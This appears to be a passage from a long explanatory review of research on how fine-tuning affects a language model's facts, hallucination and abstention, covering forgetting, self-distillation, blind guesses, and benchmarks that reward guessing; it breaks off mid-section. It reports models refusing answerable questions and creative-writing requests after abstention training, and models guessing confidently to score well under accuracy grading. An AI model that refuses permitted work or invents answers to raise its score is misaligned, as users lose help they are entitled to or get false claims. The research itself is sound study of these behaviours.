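Fine-tuning on questions teaches a model both how to answer in the expected format and any new facts the answers contain. Kaplan and colleagues separated the two by using only facts from the top and bottom SliCK categories, HighlyKnown and Unknown. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 facts from each category. They measured how much old knowledge survived by testing the model on other HighlyKnown facts held out of training.

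Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and leveled off afterward. When the researchers trained on known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed stable. They also tried updating only some parts of the model. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

| Training facts | Parts updated | New facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
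|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown | All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown | Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Known and unknown | Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Known only | All | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Updating only attention protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. Updating smaller pieces of the feed-forward part gave results in between. With one piece updated, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and held-out accuracy was 91.8%. With another, it learned 24.2% and held-out accuracy was 88.3%. The damage therefore depends on how much the model learns. Freezing parts of the model is useful mainly when a developer wants to teach a format, and would not help someone who wants to add facts such as The Lantern's prices.

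Which parts are best to freeze may also depend on the model. Kaplan and colleagues state that in larger models, updating all the attention parameters still causes forgetting, and only updating a single component of attention prevents it. Their detailed results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show no such difference.

Accuracy fell more on the less secure MaybeKnown facts, from about 64% to 43%. WeaklyKnown facts showed the opposite pattern. Training on known facts alone cut accuracy from roughly 16% to 5%, while training on the full mixture left it at about 14%. Training only on secure facts can apparently make weakly known ones harder to recall, which fits the earlier result that MaybeKnown examples are worth keeping.

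### Self-distillation

To add new facts with less damage, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. It has three steps:

1. Train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher.
3. Continue training the original, called the student, on both known and unknown facts, with an extra penalty whenever its probabilities differ from the teacher's.

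The loss in the third step is

total loss = prediction loss + λ × τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the tokens. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is a temperature applied to both sets of probabilities. The researchers set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

A student can learn a new answer even while it is penalized for diverging from a teacher that gives that answer a low probability. Suppose the right answer is Greece, and the teacher gives Italy 60%, France 30% and Greece 10%. With these settings, the total loss is lowest when the student gives Greece about 61%, Italy 30% and France 9%. Greedy decoding then produces Greece, because it is the most likely answer. But the student gives Greece a lower probability than it would after ordinary training, and it still ranks Italy above France, as the teacher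 does.

Self-distillation left held-out accuracy at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak, and the student still learned 93.4% of the new facts. Methods that restrain changes to the model's parameters did much worse. The best of them, LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, left held-out accuracy at 83.4%.

The penalty helps mostly by preserving the teacher's most likely tokens. In a related experiment with invented place names, ordinary training caused a drop of about 10 points. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens limited the drop to about 3 points, matching the full penalty. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

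SDFT, a different method with a similar name, trains on answers that the student writes itself. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested it on recent news that the models knew almost nothing about. SDFT preserved old abilities best, but the models got less than 11% of the questions about the news right, presumably because their own answers rarely contained the new facts. The paper's alternative, GCD, matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts but preserved old abilities only slightly better. *MixSD* (2026) builds its training targets by mixing text that the base model writes with and without access to the new information. It reports a better balance between learning new facts and preserving old abilities than either ordinary fine-tuning or earlier self-distillation methods.

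### Three explanations for the damage

Kaplan and colleagues considered three reasons why learning new facts might damage old ones. All three can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | How the damage would occur | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of answering | The model learns to answer whether or not it knows | Any unknown facts cause similar damage |
| Limited capacity | New facts take up space that old facts need | Damage grows with the number of new facts, whatever their names |
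| Interference | Learning a fact also changes the entries for similar names | Damage is greatest when new names resemble old ones |

To test them, the researchers made up place names and taught the model which country each place was in. Some names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), combined pieces of real ones. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Apart from the names, the questions, countries and training procedure were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

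After the model had learned a million new facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points when the new facts used city-like place names and by at most 4 points when they used random identifiers. Changing the answers made little difference. Accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points with city-like names and by about 4 points with random identifiers, whether the countries given as answers were real, had invented names or were random codes.

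In another test with 10,000 new facts, the researchers replaced one or two tokens in each city-like name with tokens of the kind used in the identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how similar the base model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
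| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are hard to explain by limited capacity, since learning a million facts about random identifiers did little harm to the facts about real places. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that the model learns a habit of answering. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city, so it might learn to guess countries for such codes without also guessing for real places. The habit would be more likely to spread to real places if the new names resembled city names.

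The model's internal representations provide separate evidence for interference. Training on city-like names shifted the representations of held-out places by about 11%. The shift was only about 5% with random identifiers or with self-distillation on city-like names, the two conditions that mostly preserved old facts.

### Bergadena, Greece and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain why similarity matters using a simple associative memory, which stores pairs and returns the second item when given the first. In their account, the model represents each place by a list of numbers, called its key. The memory uses the key to compute a score for every country and returns the one with the highest score.

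Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece changes the memory so that Bergadena's key produces a higher score for Greece. Milan has a similar key, so its score for Greece rises too. For any old place and any possible answer,

change in score = η × (push toward that answer) × (overlap between the new and old keys)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The overlap is the similarity between the two keys, and it is the only part of the formula that depends on the old place.

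Suppose that Milan's score is 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece, a margin of 2, and that learning each of three new Greek places raises Milan's score for Greece by an amount equal to the overlap. With an overlap of 0.7, the score for Greece rises by 2.1 to 5.1, and the model answers that Milan is in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it rises only to 3.3, and the model still answers Italy.

In the experiment, the new places were spread across many countries, so many of the pushes partly canceled out. What remains behaves roughly like random noise, and the chance of forgetting an old fact rises as this ratio falls:

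m / (η × √(M × average squared overlap / d))

Here m is the old fact's margin, M is the number of new facts, and d is the number of values in a key. Learning a hundred times as many new facts makes the noise ten times as large. MaybeKnown facts presumably had smaller margins than HighlyKnown ones, so the formula may also explain why they were damaged more.

Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which facts are at greater risk, because it does not accurately predict the amount of damage. Increasing the overlap from 0.45 to 0.71 makes the noise in the formula about 1.6 times as large, but the measured damage was about five times as large. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, although the researchers found that representations drift.

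The account offers a reason why self-distillation works better than limiting changes to the parameters. The damage appears in the scores of competing answers, and self-distillation keeps those scores near their old values. A limit on parameter changes applies equally whether or not the new name resembles an old one.

### Whether the old facts are gone

A model that answers a question wrongly after fine-tuning may still have the fact stored but have trouble recalling it, and some answers scored as wrong may be correct. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions, and its score on general trivia fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning. In 77.3% of them, the main problem was the format or length of the new answer. Given four example questions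 and answers, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

Format is a poor explanation for the results of Kaplan and colleagues, because they used the same format for training and testing, and training on known facts alone did little harm. However, the old facts could still be in the model but hard to retrieve.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found signs that learning new facts damages old ones. Their experiments mainly used Qwen 2.5 1.5B and invented people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. When every training question about one attribute, such as majors, concerned a person the model didn't know, its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Even a few questions about unknown people did severe damage if they were the only ones about that attribute, but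 the damage was much smaller if the training set also included questions about the same attribute for known people.

After such training, the model attended less to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. The researchers then trained on unknown facts first and known facts last. When known facts made up a fifth of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in random order gave lower accuracy. The known facts at the end helped even with attributes they didn't cover, so they probably restored access to facts that the model still had.

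This seems to conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention stays stable, but the experiments differ in model, training and measurement, so both findings may hold. Changing the feed-forward part could also alter attention indirectly, because later layers compute attention from the output of earlier layers. That would explain how updating only the feed-forward part could cause the full damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

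*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can both lose access to facts and lose the facts themselves. The researchers pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled only those of the second group. Accuracy on the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered without further training on that group, and later declined slowly.

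If all the new facts are about places in southern Europe, for example, training can reduce the loss most quickly by shifting the answers for every place toward southern Europe. The model then no longer places Oslo in Norway, although it still contains the information that distinguishes Oslo from other cities. Once the model has learned the new places individually, this general shift becomes a hindrance, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual entries build up and cause the slow, lasting decline.

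When Palit and colleagues removed the shared shift from the model's internal representations, the early collapse disappeared. When the new answers were spread across both groups' answers, the model showed only the slow decline. The countries in the main tests with Bergadena were also spread evenly, so those tests probably measured mostly lasting damage. The sudden early drop that Zucchet and colleagues saw may have been partly a loss of access to the old facts, since accuracy on the original people never fell to zero.

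### Ordinary instruction data

Developers rarely fine-tune a chat assistant on thousands of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. They then tested the model on 229 facts it could state correctly before this training. They also used another model to judge how often its responses to 200 instructions were better than reference responses.

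| Training | Held-out accuracy at the end | Fall from the peak | Preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 86.0% | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

The peak, 86.9%, is the highest accuracy in any of the three runs. The ordinarily fine-tuned model lost only 2.6 points from its own starting point, or about six questions. Self-distillation and attention-only training differ by about two questions, too few to show which preserves facts better. The preference scores also varied by 1 to 2 points between tests of the same base model, so self-distillation may not have improved the responses over ordinary fine-tuning.

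All the models in this study had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost 11 to 12 points after ordinary fine-tuning, somewhat less than the smallest lost. Dang and colleagues confirmed their key findings in a model with 32 billion parameters, but leading assistants are presumably much larger, and the size of the effect in them is unknown.

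Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers that were right before fine-tuning, so their results also leave out most invented details. If a base model guesses the wrong price for The Lantern, self-distillation could help preserve that guess, because it keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's whether or not they are true.

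## What fine-tuning teaches a model to do when it does not know

Some invented details replace facts the model learned and then lost, as when it places Milan in Greece, but most concern things it never learned, such as a stranger's birthday. Fine-tuning may also change how the model responds to questions about the latter. The best-known argument about this comes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, which the technology site The Decoder summarized.

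### Schulman's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Pretraining leaves a model with a store of facts, which Schulman compared to a graph of linked facts.
2. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples mostly teaches the model how to turn that store into answers, without adding to it.
3. If the store contains the answer to a training question, such as the genre of *Star Wars*, the model learns to report what it knows.
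4. If the store lacks the answer, the model learns to answer anyway. Schulman's example was a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, put to a model that had never come across *Solo*.
5. The people who write the examples can't see what the store contains, so they can't avoid such questions.

Even true answers from a careful expert can therefore teach a model to guess.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to withhold facts it has learned if the annotator doesn't know them. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, imagine an annotator who doesn't know who succeeded Joe Biden as US president and writes "I don't know". If the model has the answer, this example trains it to refuse questions it could get right.

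Leo Gao of OpenAI had described both dangers in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. The post extends them from facts to skills. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator. A model that imitates this person but is worse at arithmetic will also seldom use one, and will make mistakes. A model that is better at arithmetic than the person will use the calculator more than it needs to.

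Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limits Schulman's argument to questions that a model has to answer from memory, so it doesn't cover summaries of a supplied text or requests for fiction. He sees two possible outcomes at the fourth step. The model may memorize the answer to that one question, which he considers harmless, or it may generalize and learn to make things up.

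Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters can add *Solo* to the store, so the second step fails. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since their model did learn facts it had not known, though slowly. The other was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper shows less hallucination after fine-tuning on demonstrations than before. But a base model already guesses, so fine-tuning on answers it does not know could leave it no worse and still fail to teach it to abstain.

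### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model does learn from questions it can't answer. They reasoned that when a question is familiar, the model can lower its loss by using what it knows. When the question is unfamiliar, the model can still lower its loss by predicting the kind of answer that unfamiliar questions usually have. They call this a "blind guess":

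blind guess = the distribution of answers with the lowest total loss over all unfamiliar training examples

After ordinary fine-tuning, a model's blind guess, meaning how it answers when it does not know, matches how often each answer appears in the training examples that were unfamiliar to it. Suppose the training set asks about 100 restaurants the model has never come across, of which 50 are cheap, 30 moderate and 20 expensive. When asked about another unfamiliar restaurant, the model answers "cheap" with 50% probability, "moderate" with 30% and "expensive" with 20%. If the developer replaces all 100 answers with "I don't know", the blind guess becomes "I don't know".

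The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and on a multiple-choice exam. They first tested the base model on each question, and counted a trivia question as unfamiliar if more than six of its 12 sampled answers were wrong. They changed only how they treated the unfamiliar training examples.

| Training | Treatment of unfamiliar examples | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
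| Multiple choice | Answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D | Close to an even spread over the four letters |
| Multiple choice | Half B and half C | Close to half B and half C |
| Trivia | True answers | Mostly wrong answers |
| Trivia | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |
| Trivia | As many "I don't know" labels as in the row above, but not matched to unfamiliar questions | A mix of answers and "I don't know", at the same rate for familiar questions |

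The B and C result probably reflects something like a blind guess on unfamiliar questions, because the model still favored the correct letter on familiar ones, whichever letter that was. The last row is the most useful for developers. The model was trained on just as many refusals, but it didn't learn when to refuse because the refusals weren't matched to what it didn't know.

Schulman had expected demonstrations to teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. The fourth row suggests that demonstrations can teach both if the labels match what the model knows. The familiarity features found in base models may make this possible.

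Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When it also lost 3 points for abstaining, it guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a random guess among four options loses only 1.75 points on average. It abstained on those questions when there was no penalty for doing so. Goldberg had pointed out that reinforcement learning can't encourage "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Kang and colleagues therefore started from models already fine-tuned to abstain 40% or 50% of the time.

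The blind guess can't quite describe how a model answers open-ended questions. By definition it ignores the question, but a model that has to name an unfamiliar city presumably still names a city. Kang and colleagues also don't establish what happens with questions that are only partly familiar. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which is close to the light fine-tuning that Schulman had in mind and may have limited how many new facts the model could memorize.

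### Reward models guess too

The reward model that scores replies during reinforcement learning can also be given unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true, and when all of them were wrong, it gave low scores.

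High scores for unfamiliar claims do more harm than low ones, because they teach the model being trained to add claims that the reward model can't check. To avoid high scores for such claims, the researchers trained what they call a conservative reward model on text from Llama 2 7B, the base model it was built from. Most of what Llama 2 7B writes about unfamiliar subjects is false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on text from GPT-3.5, which can state many facts that Llama 2 7B can't.

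They used both to train models that write biographies and plot summaries. The table gives the average share of facts that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia's opening sentences | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with the conservative reward model produced texts with at least as many true facts as the fine-tuned model's and fewer false ones, so the gain in accuracy didn't come only from shorter answers. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model described a yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model left out Jimmy and called the show a series of short films featuring puppets. It was right about the puppets, but the show was a television series.

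### Early attempts to teach abstention

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had already tried matching labels to a model's knowledge. Their method has the base model answer every training question once. It always keeps the true answer as the target, and adds "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses *R-Tuning* partly because it is widely adopted, but replaces the target answer with a refusal when the model doesn't know it.

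*R-Tuning* ranked each model's answers by confidence and scored how consistently the right answers came before the wrong ones. Across three models and four test sets, its method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. Many of the gains were tiny, but with LLaMA 13B on familiar exam subjects, the score rose from 51.9 to 68.9.

The *R-Tuning* models refused to answer 87% to 99% of questions with false premises or made-up concepts, while ordinarily fine-tuned models refused 1% to 35%. But these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

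In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to keep unknown facts out of the training targets. They first had Llama 2 7B write biographies. The model was more accurate when it could consult retrieved documents, so those biographies looked like better training examples than the ones it wrote from memory. The table shows the average number of facts per biography after each kind of training. Preference training teaches a model to favor one of two answers over the other.

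| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| None, but with documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuning on biographies written from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| Preference for the model's more accurate biographies from memory | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| Preference for biographies written with documents over those from memory | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

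Training on more accurate text made the model less accurate, as Schulman's argument predicts. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only about two points, which could be noise with 183 test biographies, but preference training lowered it much more. The preference-trained model wrote about 48 facts per biography, although the biographies it had learned to prefer resembled ones with about 35, so it had learned to add detail without a source.

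The full *FLAME* method has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model on human answers to requests that don't call for facts and on the base model's own answers to requests that do. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 44.7% under ordinary fine-tuning to 49.5%. Wrong facts fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9, and a judge model rated the two versions' answers about equally helpful. On another set of factual requests, the share of correct facts didn't improve. When the base model was prompted with five example biographies, 53.1% of its facts were correct, more than for either fine-tuned version, but it wrote only 15.3 correct facts per biography. The second stage is preference training that favors both accuracy and helpfulness. After both stages, 47.9% of the facts in biographies were correct, compared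 with 42.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness alone.

### Small models trained on a larger model's answers

Schulman also predicted that small models would invent more if developers trained them on the output of larger ones, because the larger model knows more. Wee and Baghdadi tested this with LLaMA 7B and 13B. Each model answered trivia questions, and the researchers kept its right answers and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". In each run, they then fine-tuned the 7B model on one of the two resulting sets of answers. The table gives results on 17,524 new questions, averaged over training runs of one to five epochs.

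| Source of the labels | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

Wee and Baghdadi take the doubling of wrong answers as confirming the prediction. But correct answers rose by the same number, so about half of the roughly 1,570 extra answers were right. The model trained on its own labels must have been refusing many questions it could have answered correctly, even if only by guessing.

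The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch in knowledge. The larger model got more questions right, so its labels contained fewer refusals, as the researchers point out. Training on fewer refusals could by itself make a model answer more often. A better test would put the same number of refusals in both training sets and vary only which questions are labeled with a refusal, as Kang and colleagues did.

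### Training data matched to the model's knowledge

The most detailed test so far is the August 2026 study by Becker and colleagues. Their Recall Rewrite method checks which claims in a training answer the base model can consistently recall. Another model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a confirming answer and at most two get a contradicting one. Qwen 3 4B passed this test for 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge. If too little of an answer remains, the method replaces it with a refusal.

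The table compares versions of Qwen 3 4B fine-tuned on the same 3,468 requests. Each test covers 500 subjects, and about half of those in the general test have no Wikipedia page. UNIT is an earlier method that deletes claims the base model gives a low probability.

| Training targets | General: share correct | General: correct claims | General: refusals | Biographies: share correct | Biographies: correct claims | Biographies: refusals |
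|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| *FLAME* | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite was the most accurate, but it halved the number of correct claims in the biographies and refused to write biographies of half the people. Judging from the figures, wrong claims fell proportionally more, from about 9,000 to 2,000. Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts a refusal as fully correct. That score rose from 34.1 to 76.4 on biographies, and much of the increase comes from the refusals. UNIT improved accuracy less but kept almost all of the detail, so some developers would prefer it.

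The fine-tuning stage of *FLAME*, the only stage tested here, didn't help, perhaps because a model with 4 billion parameters writes worse training answers than one with 70 billion. Another possible reason is that a base model usually invents its answer to an unfamiliar question, so training on that answer still pairs unfamiliar questions with confident answers.

To test the cause more directly, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims among the claims requiring knowledge, but kept the requests and the number of refusals in training (302) the same. With only known claims, 51.8% of claims in the biographies were correct and the model refused 214 of the 500 requests. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims, 39.5% were correct and the model refused 13 requests. With only unknown claims, 39.1% were correct and it refused 4. Only the first model learned to refuse often, because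 the other two training sets also included confident answers about things the model didn't know, much like the mismatched labels in the trivia experiment. The answers in the first set were somewhat longer, which the researchers couldn't control.

A separate benchmark, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, shows how often Recall Rewrite refuses questions it should answer. The refusal rates for answerable questions can be calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

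| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused: human answers | Unanswerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused: human answers | Answerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Noun replaced by a nonexistent one | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Refusals of answerable questions roughly doubled. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, because a small model can't correctly answer every answerable question. Others are clearly mistakes. On a test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, where inventing details is the task. Average performance on general tests of coding, math, instruction-following and truthfulness fell only from 69.8 to 68.9.

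### Lost facts and facts never known

Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts damage old ones mainly by interfering with similar entries. Gekhman and colleagues had interpreted the same kind of damage as a habit of answering without a basis. The results of Kang and colleagues seem to support the habit interpretation, but they concern blind guesses on questions that the model could never answer, while Kaplan and colleagues count wrong answers to questions that it used to get right.

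Guessing and interference can both occur in the same model, since neither explains all the results. A habit of guessing doesn't explain why a model would misplace Milan, whose location it has no need to guess, and interference doesn't explain why relabeling unfamiliar examples makes a model abstain on other unfamiliar questions. The two effects correspond to Goldberg's two possibilities. If the model generalizes from an unknown answer, it learns to guess. If it memorizes the answer, it may damage its knowledge of similar facts, so memorizing is less safe than Goldberg thought.

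One experiment could measure both effects. A researcher would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same known places, plus one of three sets of unknown places. Each copy would then answer questions about real places that the base model knew and about city-like places that no copy had seen.

| Unknown places in training | Known places answered wrongly | Answers invented for unseen places |
|---|---|---|
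| City-like names, with countries | Many, if interference is right | Many, if the habit is real |
| Random codes, with countries | Few, if interference is right | Many, if the habit spreads from codes to names |
| City-like names, with "I don't know" | Few | Few, if the habit is real |

Kaplan and colleagues have already compared the first two rows on known places, but the third row and the test on unseen places are still missing. The researcher should also test each copy before it has memorized the individual answers. By then, interference should have done little damage, but the copy could already have the habit.

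Refusals would need to be counted separately from facts because their effects add up. In the associative memory of Kaplan and colleagues, teaching the model to answer "I don't know" about Bergadena would also raise the score of "I don't know" for Milan. Refusals all raise the score of the same answer, whereas the effects of facts about many different countries cancel out. If the formula holds here, interference could be one cause of over-refusal, although the known places in the training set would work against this.

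### Relabeling a restaurant

The record for The Copper Kettle lists its name, food and area but no price. How to relabel a training example about it depends on whether the model has to work from the record or from memory.

| Task | Ordinary target | Relabeled target |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the record | "The Copper Kettle is a moderately priced French restaurant in the city center." | "The Copper Kettle is a French restaurant in the city center." |
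| Give the price from memory, when the base model doesn't know it | "Meals there are moderately priced." | "I don't know what meals cost there." |
| Give the price from memory, when the base model knows it | "Meals there are moderately priced." | "Meals there are moderately priced." |

In the first row, the price should be removed even if the model knows it, because the record doesn't contain it. In the other two rows, the right label depends on what the model knows, so a training set made for one model may teach another to guess or to withhold facts it knows. *R-Tuning* would keep the price in the second row and add "I am unsure". That teaches the model to express doubt but still trains it on a fact it doesn't know, so long training could cause interference.

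Prices are also easy to guess, so it is difficult to tell which ones a model knows. Suppose a base model knows nothing about a restaurant that happens to be cheap, and says "cheap" half of the time. Under the rule Kang and colleagues used for trivia, the question counts as familiar if at least six of 12 answers are right, which would happen by luck 61% of the time. The developer would then keep "cheap" as the target and teach the model to guess. Asking the model about made-up restaurants would help detect this guessing. If it calls those cheap just as often, its right answers about real ones are weak evidence that it knows their prices.

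## Training and grading that reward truth or reward guessing

Relabeled examples can teach a model to leave out a price it doesn't know, but developers usually then train the model on scored replies and choose between versions partly by their benchmark results. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that most of these scores reward guessing, and that this helps explain why assistants still invent details despite so much work to prevent it.

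### What a guess is worth

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. If two models know the same facts but only one abstains when unsure, the one that guesses will get the higher score.

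Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right,

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

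| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at 30% sure | At 50% sure | At 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 |

The 50% column applies to the price of The Lantern, where the best guess, "cheap", is right half the time. Accuracy grading rewards a model for guessing "cheap", but with a threshold of 0.75, the model loses one point on average by making that guess.

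The preprint's first version misprints the penalty for a 0.75 confidence threshold as 2. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 correctly gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though the instructions require it to abstain.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that one model can in principle score best whatever the penalty is by adjusting how often it answers. With a hidden penalty, the size the grader picks can determine whether a model that answers less often outscores one that answers more often, and developers would have trouble agreeing on that size.

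### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards treat an admission of ignorance.

| Benchmarks | How they grade | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH, Humanity's Last Exam | Mostly comparison with a reference answer | None |
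| IFEval | Checks on whether the reply follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Tests run on a software patch | None |
| WildBench | A model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may score a made-up answer above an honest "I don't know." Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. Models used as graders also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

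The survey is small and covers only what the leaderboards feature. One of the four, HELM, draws on a much larger collection in which "I don't know" is the right answer to some questions. For example, one question is about who planted a bomb, but the text gives only the religions of two people seen running away.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding one good hallucination benchmark would not change much. A single test can be enough for some faults. For example, if a model opens too many replies with "Certainly", its developer can measure that and train it away without hurting other scores. But abstaining lowers accuracy on most other benchmarks, so they want those benchmarks to change their scoring.

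Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this measure is a poor substitute for counting false answers. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would get a perfect calibration score.

### A careful model with a lower score

The problem appears in OpenAI's o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5-mini. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked both models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, once without mentioning the scoring and once with an instruction to always make a best guess.

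| Instructions | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about scoring | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Nothing about scoring | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Always guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Always guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy in the first comparison, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy in the second. The instruction to guess led it to answer an additional 62% or so of the questions, which raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. If the instruction didn't change the answers it would have given anyway, its extra guesses were right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without the instruction. So GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions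 it would have got wrong, but abstaining still lowered its accuracy score.

It was still overconfident. With a one-point penalty, its first set of answers would score −4.8 per 100 questions, slightly worse than saying "I don't know" every time.

The same study tested whether the scoring method affects the case for a simple remedy. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores for four models that were at the frontier in early 2026.

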